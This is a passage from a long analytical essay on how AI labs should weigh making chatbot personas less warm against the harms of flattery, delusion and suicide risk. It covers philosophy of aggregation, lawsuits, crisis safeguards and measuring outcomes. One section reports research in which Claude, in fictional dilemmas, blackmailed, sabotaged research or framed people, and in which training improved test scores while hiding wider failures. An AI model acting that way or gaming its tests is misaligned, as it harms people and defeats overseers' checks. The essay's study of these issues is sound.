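| 50 | 0 | Loss of 30 minutes | about +860 |
| 50 | 0 | Loss of 2 hours | about −2,560 |
| 50 | 20 | Loss of 30 minutes | about +60 |
| 50 | 60 | None | −400 |
| 50 | 20 | Gain of 10 minutes | about +1,580 |

Removing excessive flattery might help many people slightly as well as a few people greatly. In the three-week trial of validation, people whose chatbot affirmed their views ended up less satisfied with their real social lives. Removing kindness, however, might harm both groups.

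The severe harms that a change causes are the hardest part of the comparison to estimate. Twenty deaths among 20 million users is one in a million, too rare for a trial of a few thousand people to detect. Brandon Estrella credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, but his case would count here only if a less warm chatbot would not have done the same.

The result also depends on what the severe harms are. If the change averted 10 deaths and 40 psychotic episodes that each took away half a year of healthy life, the benefit would fall from 2,000 life-years to 420, and the break-even loss from 53 minutes to 11. A fuller count would add the families' grief, which is also a severe harm.

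The existing trials of warmth are also too imprecise to estimate the average loss. The British trial's margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. If living one standard deviation lower for a year is as bad as losing a tenth of a healthy year, then with a drop of 0.05 each user would lose the equivalent of 0.005 of a healthy year, or about 44 hours. That is 50 times the break-even loss. A result that is reassuring for any one user is therefore compatible with a total loss that greatly outweighs 50 deaths, or with a total gain of the same size.

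This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of the answer, including a lab that claims its change obviously saved lives, and to start small. If the true loss were two hours per user per year, 200,000 of the 20 million users would lose about four life-years in total during a month's trial. Applying the same change to everyone for a year would leave users as a whole about 2,560 life-years worse off.

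### Whether small losses can outweigh a death

The equation assumes that enough small losses can outweigh a death. Many people find that repugnant, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) explains why. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so different people's complaints can't be added together.

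In his best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and will suffer an hour of severe pain unless the station interrupts a football match that a huge audience is enjoying. No single viewer has a complaint comparable to his, so the station should interrupt the match however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, no user in the invented example who loses 53 minutes has a complaint comparable to that of someone who would die, whether there are 20 million such users or 20 billion.

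Derek Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argued that this can't be right, because a community that always chose this way would make everyone worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a philosophy blog post, quotes the argument. In it, a community of just over a million people faces a series of choices between giving one person an extra year of life and giving each of the others an extra minute. If the community favours the one person every time, until everyone has had a turn, each person gains a year (about half a million minutes) but misses a million minutes, and so loses about a year overall.

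One commenter on the post objected that a series of choices can be wrong even if no single choice in it is. The reply was that this can happen when the effect of each choice depends on the others, but that saving one person from a year of pain is worth just as much whether or not someone else has also been saved. The reply seems right about the value of each choice. A single persona change won't bring about Parfit's result, but a society that ignored small losses whenever it regulated cars, medicines or chatbots might come close to it.

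In a later talk, *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit gave a different explanation of why it seems wrong to sacrifice one person for many. In his example, Jack will die at 30 and some other people will live to 70 unless doctors intervene. The doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let the others live to 75. Parfit thought it fairly plausible that they should help Jack even if there were 20 or more others, but not if there were a very large number.

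Parfit then changed the example so that everyone will die at 30. The doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let Jack and a million others live to 35. Scanlon's rule favours giving Jack his 40 extra years, a result Parfit called clearly false. He concluded that Jack's claim is strong in the original case because Jack is much worse off than the others. In Parfit's view, utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits and burdens are distributed, not by adding them up.

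A lab could amend the equation to give extra weight to the years lost by someone who dies at 16, because that person is far worse off than someone with a less friendly chatbot. If it counted those years double, the break-even loss in the example would rise from 53 minutes to 105. Choosing the weight is a moral judgement that people will disagree about, and no trial can determine it. But with any finite weight, a large enough loss to ordinary users can still outweigh the years saved.

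Scanlon has moved some way towards his critics. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes him as calling his own treatment of the problem the least satisfactory part of the book. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he says it was a mistake to rule out adding up different people's reasons altogether. A person who objects to a principle must take into account everyone who would suffer if it were rejected, and their reasons can add up. He now asks which reasons are relevant to a particular decision, and admits that he has no general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

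He returns to the transmitter room to show what he means. Jones's pain is clearly a good enough reason to disappoint the viewers, even if the station promised them an uninterrupted match and some of them paid for it. Their enjoyment then doesn't count against helping Jones, however many of them there are. But when the station schedules routine maintenance, it should consider how many people will be watching.

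The same distinction is useful for a lab. If a chatbot is encouraging someone to die, other users' enjoyment of its manner is no reason to let it continue. But there may be several ways to prevent such conversations, and some would spoil the chatbot for many more people than others would. The small losses are relevant to choosing among them, just as the viewers' enjoyment is relevant to deciding when to do maintenance.

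Averages can also make losses look smaller than they are. The 53-minute average might reflect almost no loss for most users and a loss of 36 days of healthy life for each of 20,000 people who had relied on the old persona. Even under Scanlon's original rule, those 20,000 would have serious complaints, though weaker ones than a person who would die. Scanlon also stresses that small effects on one person can add up over time. A fair comparison should therefore consider the effect of living under the new policy for years, which may be much worse than having one dull conversation.

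Another difficulty for the view that small benefits never outweigh a life is that we ordinarily accept small risks of death for small benefits, as Dougherty discusses in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. People drive across town for a slightly better dinner, although driving occasionally kills someone. In the invented example, each of the 20 million users has on average a 1 in 400,000 chance of being one of the 50 who die. Since each death would take away 40 years of life, that chance amounts to an average loss of 53 minutes per user. A well-informed adult who valued the warm persona more than those 53 minutes could sensibly accept the risk.

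But this argument works only if everyone shares the risk. If it falls entirely on the most vulnerable 1% of users, each of those 200,000 people has a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying, equivalent to losing more than three and a half days of life, and the other 19.8 million have no risk. Most users would then enjoy the warm persona while only the vulnerable bear its risk. Chatbots seem closer to this case, and the unequal risk is a better objection to the equation than the claim that small losses never add up.

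### Harm, withheld benefits and consent

Another objection is that harming someone is worse than withholding a benefit. A chatbot whose flattery draws a man into a delusion has harmed him, while making the chatbot less friendly takes away something pleasant that the lab may never have owed its users. On this view, the harm should count for more than the lost benefit even when the life-years are equal.

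This argument has some merit and supports giving extra weight to harms that the chatbot contributes to. But it is less convincing when people have come to rely on the persona. A doctor who drops a patient mid-treatment does something worse than one who never took the patient on. A lab that encouraged people to confide in its chatbot, and charged some of them for it, is in a similar position to a station that sold its viewers an uninterrupted match. The lab may still be right to make the change, but it can't describe the result as merely giving users less.

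Withdrawing support could also lead to deaths. *Chatbot Safety* (Insel, 2026) suggests that more people may now turn to chatbots than to therapists for psychological support. About 36 million American adults (13.4%) are in outpatient therapy. If as many relied on chatbots, and a cooler manner led to one additional death per million, 36 more people would die. This hypothetical calculation shows only that a very small increase in individual risk could cause dozens of deaths. Suicidal language rose on companion forums after some abrupt changes, but no study has shown that a persona change led to a death.

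People who want much stricter safeguards may still want a warm chatbot. In Frances (2025), *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who works on suicide prevention, argues that a chatbot should lead people to human help instead of trying to provide therapy itself. In her view, it can first make someone in distress feel connected, then steer them towards a person who can help. If she is right, someone in a crisis needs a chatbot that is warm enough to keep them talking but firmly refuses to help with any plan to die.

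Consent is a more serious problem for labs, because vulnerable users did not knowingly accept the risk. Frances and two other psychiatrists complain in *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that companies provided neither a warning nor screening to protect the patients most at risk. A patient can discuss the danger with a doctor before starting an antidepressant, but a 15-year-old who opens a chatbot for homework help has no such conversation. A man who is becoming manic may be unable to recognise that he is in danger.

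The users who would lose something from a persona change didn't agree to that either. This reply has some force for adults who understand the risk and want to keep a warm chatbot, but little for children or people whose illness affects their judgement, because they can't give the kind of consent that would make the risk acceptable. A lab therefore has a stronger duty to protect them than the equation alone implies. It doesn't follow that the lab should make the chatbot colder, since some of the people who can't consent to the risk may also depend most on the support.

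### Lawsuits and revenue

Labs weigh these harms and losses under legal pressure. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI by 1 December. State attorneys general are also gaining confidence. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits these officials filed against OpenAI in October echo many of the claims that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had settled in August.

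The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. In October it subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its stock-market listing. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

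*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links this inquiry to security incidents that the companies had not disclosed, and warm personas are not its main subject. Still, a company that expects regulators to read its internal documents has a reason to show that it responded to every known danger, and it can easily point to a visible change in its chatbot's manner.

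Press coverage adds to the pressure. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) describes a January 2026 New York Times report on more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences of patients' chatbot use were overwhelmingly negative. One forensic psychiatrist said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people facing violent felony charges whom she had evaluated the year before. Clinicians are well placed to recognise such cases, but they see people who are ill, and someone a chatbot comforted at home may never need an appointment.

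These pressures make a lab notice some harms and overlook others. A family can sue over a death that followed months of flattery, but if their son died after losing a chatbot he relied on, they would find it much harder to prove what caused his death. Nobody sues over a slightly worse conversation. A lab that tried only to reduce its legal risk would therefore make its chatbot less warm than is best for its users.

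Frances argues that a safer chatbot would be less engaging, less attractive to users and much less profitable. He gives no figures, but OpenAI's internal target for more daily users suggests why a lab might hesitate to make its chatbot safer. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, an article in a forensic psychiatry journal, similarly argues that makers of commercial chatbots in general have an incentive to promote engagement, and that oversight often comes only after a crisis.

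Usage is also a poor measure of what users gain, since a chatbot can become more engaging without making people healthier. If a lab counted every lost hour of conversation as a loss to its users, it would overstate the value of warmth and treat a sleepless man's all-night sessions as a benefit.

In *Warning*, an article for the British Journal of Psychiatry, Frances says chatbots' ability to engage and validate is useful for most users, who have everyday problems or milder disorders, but dangerous for a minority with severe disorders. He complains that companies put engagement before the safety of that minority, and says OpenAI made engagement nearly its sole priority.

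OpenAI's release of the flattering update in April 2025 partly supports Frances. But "nearly its sole priority" is too strong, since the company soon withdrew the update and later trained its models to respond better to people in distress. Frances might answer that bad publicity forced these changes. He thinks OpenAI is vulnerable to "media shaming, lawsuits, and dogged advocacy", and another commentary, in Psychiatric Times (2025), names legal liability and media exposure as the two selfish reasons for companies to regulate themselves.

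Commercial and legal pressure can favour the same decision, as they did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. So few people still chose the model by early 2026 that retiring it probably cost the company little revenue, while keeping it would have left the company open to more lawsuits. Both pressures applied however much the model was worth to the few people who still depended on it.

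## Choosing and announcing a response

Legal pressure encourages labs to choose a visible response, but the most visible option is rarely the most precise. A lab could correct the chatbot's replies in a few thousand dangerous conversations, change how it talks to everyone, or do something in between. The table lists nine options, ordered roughly from narrow to broad, and the most likely way each could backfire.

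| Response | Whom it reaches | How it could backfire | How that would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better replies in a crisis | People who show signs of crisis | Stock replies feel like rejection | People leave right after a safety reply |
| Routing to a more careful model | People whose messages trigger the router | Users hide their distress | Fewer disclosures, but as many crises |
| Limits on very long chats | The heaviest users | People carry on in a new chat | New chats begin within minutes of the limit |
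| Age checks | Teenagers, and adults mistaken for them | Teenagers lie or go elsewhere | Many adults appeal, and teenagers turn up on other services |
| Removing sycophancy | Everyone, mainly when they are wrong | The chatbot becomes argumentative, or improves only on tests | It disputes true statements, or still flatters in unfamiliar situations |
| Tone settings | Users who change them | People at risk choose flattery | Severe cases concentrate in one setting |
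| Warnings | Everyone who reads them | People who benefit stop using the chatbot | Use falls most among people at low risk |
| A cooler default | Everyone | People lose support | Distress rises among those who used it for support |
| Retiring the model | Everyone still using it | Users grieve, and the replacement has new faults | Distress rises after the date, and new kinds of bad reply appear |

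A narrow response is usually the better starting point because its mistakes affect fewer people, but it has to apply to the kinds of conversations that caused the harm.

### OpenAI's crisis safeguards

The narrowest option is to retrain the chatbot to recognise a crisis and guide the person towards help. OpenAI did this in an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's answers. OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

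| Type of conversation | Fall in faulty replies in real use | Failure rate in automated tests | Fall in faulty replies as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | from 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | from 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | from 50% to 3% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns show comparisons with the August version of GPT-5. A faulty reply is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's own guides to good and bad behaviour. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model, so a better score partly means that the model had learned the criteria used to score it. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check and show smaller gains, though the different baseline could explain some of that. Clinicians also agreed with one another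 on only 71% to 77% of replies, so even a perfect score would reflect one view of good care.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the automated tests by checking whether a reply contained anything that OpenAI's policies disallow. A cold or needlessly cautious reply could therefore pass. OpenAI reported no results on whether the new model was less warm, how often it treated an ordinary bad day as an emergency, or whether users felt better or sought help afterwards. The addendum does show a possible side effect. On about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%, though these changes are small and may be partly chance.

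A later update dealt with danger that builds up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the model can consult in a later conversation. With the update, safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. It also compared ordinary conversations with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. Every narrow safeguard needs a similar check of how it affects ordinary conversations.

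### Refusals and hotline messages

A few years ago, many chatbots did not mention a crisis line. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a test of five older tools on 30 questions each, found a hotline number in only 24% of replies. Google's Gemini gave a number in 29 of its 30 replies but was supportive in only 6, while ChatGPT was supportive in 29 but never gave a number.

Chatbots' first replies to users who disclose suicidal thoughts are now much better. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help (up to ten times) and then changed the subject. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies.

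After that, the chatbots differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, almost always stopped after the first. It isn't obvious which is better, because the Claude models continued to ask whether the user was safe in nearly every reply, whereas Gemini hardly ever asked once the subject had changed. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A warm persona may therefore interfere with the referrals a chatbot is supposed to make, though a correlation across 17 chatbots can't establish that.

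Volunteers in suicide prevention learn to ask what makes it hard to get help, but few of the chatbots asked. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% included this question. If a girl won't call a crisis line because she is afraid her parents will overhear, repeating the number won't help, but telling her about a text service might.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that safety messages can themselves do harm, because a distressed person can feel abandoned and become less willing to seek help when a chatbot that has been listening closely suddenly answers with a script. They propose a gradual transition in which the chatbot would acknowledge the feeling, explain in plain words what it can't do, offer two to four safe options and help plan the next step.

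The proposal is based on an analogy with psychotherapy and a few users' accounts, so it is still a hypothesis. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, a clinical audit, adds a little support. Three patients reported worse suicidal thoughts after using a chatbot, and several patients described replies that felt dismissive. But depression can make a neutral reply feel like rejection, and the audit can't show what effect a gentler reply would have had. None of this justifies supplying dangerous information or leaving out the crisis line. A lab could sensibly have the chatbot give the referral first, in case the person reads no further, and then continue the conversation.

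### Routing, time limits and age checks

OpenAI announced its plan for routing, along with parental controls, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). In the statement that Willison reproduced, Turley added that each switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. Someone who doesn't ask may notice only that ChatGPT's familiar tone has changed during a painful conversation. A visible label would be more honest, but users would also learn from it that the system had classified them as at risk.

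It is hard to tell how much routing to safer models helps, because OpenAI introduced it and other safeguards at around the same time as its retrained model. The 65% fall in faulty replies about suicide in real use may reflect both the retraining and the safeguards.

Limits on long chats address a different problem, which is that a model's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. A lab can suggest a break, as ChatGPT does, or end the chat after a set number of messages. Starting a new chat removes weeks of shared delusion from the model's context, but it can also remove the warning signs. A man who says goodbye to his family in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in the next may get an ordinary answer. Safety summaries are meant to prevent this. Without something like them, a hard limit could make danger harder to detect.

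Age checks protect the group least able to accept the risk, but they misclassify people. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and a system that estimates age from behaviour identifies 45 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. It flags about 93 people in total. Just over half of them are adults, who have to prove their age or use the restricted version.

Knowing a user's age doesn't help if the replies stay the same. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. In other tests, chatbots had become much better at responding when simulated teenagers stated suicidal thoughts directly. Teenagers often hint instead, so a lab should also test how its chatbot responds to hints.

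### Removing the flattery and keeping the warmth

If flattery caused the harm, the lab should train the model to disagree kindly. It can use example conversations in which the chatbot is gentle with the user but firm about the facts, and reward the model for holding its position when a user pushes back. The change affects every user, but people will notice it mainly when they are wrong. The trials suggest that the chatbot could drop its worst flattery without seeming colder to most users.

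Making sure that the change takes effect in the right conversations is harder. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) notes that models' character traits can shift unexpectedly and that their source is poorly understood. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment on this in *Teaching Claude Why*, although it concerned unethical actions, not tone. They put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

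The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which it behaved well. Training on about 10,000 examples reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding more reasoning about ethics to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. But this direct training didn't reduce bad behaviour in a broader audit, and the improved test score made the wider problem harder to detect.

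A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, worked better. Training on these examples matched the larger set's result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct rose to 19%.

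A lab trying to reduce sycophancy could easily make the first mistake. It might generate thousands of chats in which a user announces a scientific breakthrough and the chatbot kindly doubts it, train the model on them, then test it on more of the same. The model would score very well, but it might still agree with a woman who had spent two months discussing messages from her dead brother. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest training the model on why honesty matters to a vulnerable person, and testing it on situations the training didn't cover.

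Even then, the lab should expect gaps where the training doesn't carry over. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct was more common when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which may be one such gap. Many users who are attached to their chatbot rename it and give it a history. If training has less effect under another name, it may fail the people the lab is most worried about. This is speculative, but a lab could test it in an afternoon.

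A change can also spread too far, so that a model trained to question delusions starts to question someone's grief. A lab could look for this using the method in Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), which analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed the values in Claude's replies on a few scales. The lab could compare the old and new personas on a scale from emotional warmth to rigour, for each topic and language.

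### Tone settings and warnings

Tone settings let people who value a friendly chatbot keep one when the default changes. These settings should change the chatbot's wording but not its honesty. Many people prefer a chatbot that affirms their views, so a setting that also controlled agreement would let them choose the most harmful quality. If severe cases were later more common among people who chose the warmest setting, the lab still couldn't be sure the setting caused them, because lonely or unwell people may be more likely to choose it.

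OpenAI's current policy leaves room for this kind of choice, because a rather cool chatbot could still follow its guidance on human agency and care. The company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including these two. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that agency is about helping people make and carry out their own informed decisions. Care covers considering the situation of anyone a reply may affect, keeping to social and professional norms, and being dependable.

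Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the revision treated language about kindness and loving humanity as only a matter of style and removed it. The objection has some merit, because kindness affects what a chatbot mentions as well as how it phrases it. The new text is more useful on paternalism, where it lets the model point out what a user might regret but not treat its guess about the user's later wishes as the user's decision. A chatbot following it could tell a sleepless man that he may see his equation differently after a night's rest, without pretending that he has agreed to stop.

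Warnings also leave the decision to the user, and antidepressant labels are a useful guide to designing them. The American warning about suicidal thoughts sits in a box at the top of the label, while in Europe the corresponding information appears in the ordinary section on precautions. Doctors can learn about the risk from either label, but the box also signals to every reader that this risk matters more than the rest of the page. That emphasis is right for a danger most readers share. For a danger that affects few of them, a lab could put the general information in the settings or help pages and show a prominent message only to people whose conversations give some reason for concern.

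A warning should also ask for something people can do. The FDA asked for a schedule of follow-up visits that hardly any doctors were meeting even before the warnings. A chatbot notice would repeat the mistake if it told parents to read every conversation, or told a user to see a therapist when the local waiting list is six months. Most people could act the same day on a notice that said, "If you've slept less than four hours a night this week, show this chat to someone you trust."

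### A cooler default, or retirement

A cooler default is easy to describe to a court or a journalist, but there is little evidence that it helps. In the British trial, people who used cold chatbots were no healthier after a month than people who used warm ones. A cooler model can also still agree with a user's delusion. A cooler default makes most sense if the lab finds that warmth itself caused the harm, perhaps because the chatbot's claims of affection kept people from leaving. Even then, the lab could remove those claims first.

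Retiring a model is reasonable when it has a dangerous fault that retraining and routing can't control. Retirement affects only those who still use the model, but they may be the people who depend on it most. The lab also has to show that the replacement is safer in the conversations that matter, and can't assume so just because the replacement was released later. Nepal and colleagues tested older and newer versions of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. In the two OpenAI lines, this persistence fell by about half, though the newer models may have compensated in other ways.

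### What the law requires

Two American states already regulate part of the response. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so it may cover a general assistant with a warm persona and a memory. As enacted, the law also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

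New York's law has applied since November 2025. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users of any age that the chatbot is not human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

As enacted, neither law requires a chatbot to be less warm or specifies what it should do when someone refuses a referral. From July 2027, California will require annual reports that include the number of crisis referrals. That number measures how often a message appeared, not whether anyone got help, so a chatbot could appear diligent in the reports by repeating a phone number ten times to a girl who was afraid to call.

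### The announcement

How much notice to give depends on what the change takes away. Users don't need notice before a chatbot stops encouraging delusions. If that correction would prevent 50 deaths a year, delaying it by a month would mean about four more deaths. But removing a persona that people rely on can cause distress, as several abrupt withdrawals seem to have done. A lab can correct the dangerous replies at once and give users a month or two of notice before removing the persona. The best notice period is a guess, and a long one may prolong the sadness for some people.

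The lab should describe the fault plainly. "In some very long conversations, the chatbot agreed with false beliefs that were harming people" is more informative than "we have improved safety", and less frightening than a headline about a chatbot that causes madness. The lab's lawyers may dislike the sentence because a plaintiff could quote it. But if the statement is vague, the press will supply the explanation, and the FDA's experience suggests people will respond to the headlines as much as to the official wording. The announcement should also say what will stay the same, and not imply that everyone who liked the old persona is ill.

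Users attached to the old persona need practical help. The lab can let them download their conversations, keep the chatbot's name and its memories of them, and try the new persona before the old one is withdrawn. It should also let them contact staff trained to respond to grief. Temporary access to the old persona may ease the transition, but the lab should offer it only after correcting the persona's dangerous behaviour, since the people who ask for it may include those at most risk. A farewell in which the chatbot claims to be heartbroken would make things worse.

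The announcement should state the date on which the lab will review the change and what result would lead the lab to reverse it. Without a date, a temporary precaution can easily become permanent. The boxed warning on antidepressants has lasted more than twenty years.

### A choice after an invented incident

Suppose a newspaper reports that three adults were hospitalised after talking for weeks to a warm chatbot that agreed each of them had a secret mission. One later died. The chatbot has 20 million users, and commentators demand that the lab make it less friendly.

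The lab's clinicians read a random sample of conversations in which users seem to be developing delusions. The chatbot endorses the delusion 2% of the time in short conversations and 20% of the time in very long ones. Its wording is equally friendly whether it endorses the belief or questions it. The lab then tests alternatives on long conversations, of which it expects 10,000 a year.

| Version | Share in which it endorses the delusion | Expected number a year |
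|---|---|---|
| Current persona | 20% | 2,000 |
| Cooler persona | 16% | 1,600 |
| Warm persona, retrained to disagree | 6% | 600 |
| Cooler persona, retrained to disagree | 5% | 500 |

Retraining prevents far more of these failures than a cooler manner does. Adding the cooler manner to retraining would prevent another 100 failures a year, which would save one life a year if one in 100 such conversations led to a death. By the earlier calculation, with 40 years of healthy life at stake, the cooler manner would be worthwhile only if it made the average user lose less than about a minute of healthy life a year. The lab can't measure a loss that small, so it chooses the retrained warm persona and agrees to reconsider if it finds evidence that warmth contributes to the harm.

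Before release, the lab tests the retrained model on conversations unlike those in its training. In role-play where the user has renamed the chatbot, the model still endorses delusions 17% of the time. Another of the lab's models does so only 4% of the time in the same conversations. The lab immediately starts routing long conversations with signs of delusion to that other model, and continues to do so for role-play after it releases the new persona. It doesn't add age checks in response to this incident, because all three people were adults. It also doesn't retire the old model before the replacement has passed the role-play test.

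Its announcement reads: "In some very long conversations, our chatbot agreed with false beliefs that were harming people. We have started sending those conversations to a more careful model. Next month we will begin introducing a version that is better at disagreeing. It will still be friendly, and it will remember what you've told it. You can try it now, and write to our support team if the change is hard for you. On 1 June we will publish what we have found. If the new version makes people less likely to seek help, we will withdraw it."

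## Measuring the net effect of a personality change

The lab in that example promised to publish its findings on 1 June, and to withdraw the new version if people became less likely to seek help. To keep that promise, it has to decide before the release what it will measure and for how long. Otherwise, critics could make the same complaint Marc Stone made about studies of the antidepressant warnings, that researchers were free to choose their dates and outcomes.

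### Outcomes that can show benefit as well as harm

If the lab counts only dangerous conversations, it will miss whatever good the old persona did. It needs to track a short list of outcomes that could either improve or worsen.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk conversations | Clinicians read random samples from each version | People may confide less in one version |
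| Wellbeing and loneliness | Questionnaires before the change and weeks afterwards | Those who feel worst may not answer |
| Reliance on the chatbot | Questions about trouble cutting down, and tests of whether people accept wrong advice | Some heavy use is useful |
| Accuracy | Questions with known answers, including some from upset or insistent users | Real users ask different questions |
| Help from other people | Follow-up questions about friends, family and clinicians | A referral is not a visit |
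| Where people go if they leave | A short exit survey, and contact a few weeks later | Few people reply |

Researchers already have good questionnaires for wellbeing. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for chatbots that serve people's long-term wellbeing, suggests asking volunteers to complete them days or weeks after a conversation. It recommends, for example, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people rate how much they agree with five statements about their lives.

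The lab should report benefits and harms separately. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scored ten models on 48,540 conversations. On psychological outcomes, the models passed 68.8% of the checks for doing good but only 44.6% of the checks for avoiding harm, a gap that an overall average would hide. Keeman and Keeman combined their six qualities into a single score, and GPT-4o (9.07) and GPT-5-mini (9.20) did not differ significantly on it, even though the newer model was better at recognising a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

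### Ratings, retention and counts of bad replies

The easiest things for a lab to measure are poor guides to whether a persona is good for people. Users rate a reply moments after reading it, when flattery is most pleasant and has not had time to do harm. After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

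Retention, the share of users who come back, is an ambiguous measure. Someone who stops using a chatbot may have made friends, switched to a less careful chatbot or gone into hospital, and someone who returns every night may be getting better or losing touch with everyone else. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which describes experiments on the mental health chatbot Ash, uses the chance that a person will return as an outcome but says that retention is not the objective. This caution is sensible because people who recover have less reason to come back.

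The number of bad replies can fall without the chatbot improving. Suppose 10,000 people a month tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it responds badly to 9% of them, or 900. If a cooler persona leads 5,000 of them to keep quiet and the chatbot still responds badly to 9% of the rest, the number of bad replies falls to 450. The lab could announce that it had halved bad replies, when half the people had stopped telling the chatbot about their distress.

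Counts of good replies have a similar weakness. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of an assistant that can transfer users to human staff. With the new version, the share of replies offering a transfer fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the rate of actual transfers hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The crisis referrals that California will count could mislead in the same way.

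### Checking a proxy before relying on it

A lab can't observe most severe harms directly, so it has to use proxies, such as a system that flags possible suicidal planning. During a small pilot, clinicians should read random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which version of the chatbot produced them. They can then estimate the flagging system's sensitivity and positive predictive value.

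Labs need to estimate the share of users in danger whom their system flags separately for each version, because a persona change may alter how people talk. Suppose 1,000 users in each group are in danger. With the old persona, 60% of them say something the system recognises, so it flags 600. With a cooler persona, they confide less and it flags 450. This would look like a 25% improvement, even though just as many people were in danger. Spielmans and colleagues raised a related objection to the poisoning proxy, since the warnings may have changed people's access to the drugs involved.

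Automated judges need the same check. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features of a reply, especially apologetic wording, shifted AI judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A persona change alters this sort of wording, so a judge could rate a chatbot as safer when only its tone has changed.

A proxy can also stop working once a lab trains its model to do well on it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained new versions using a reward model, which predicts which replies people will find more engaging. On users' conversations, the reward model rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high score. But in a test with real users, engagement depth was 2.9% lower with the twelfth version. The team now aims to keep that score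 below 65%.

Finally, the lab should check whether the proxy predicts outcomes outside the chat. It could ask consenting users a month later whether they had needed urgent care, and see whether users the system had flagged were more likely to say yes.

### Random assignment and a holdout group

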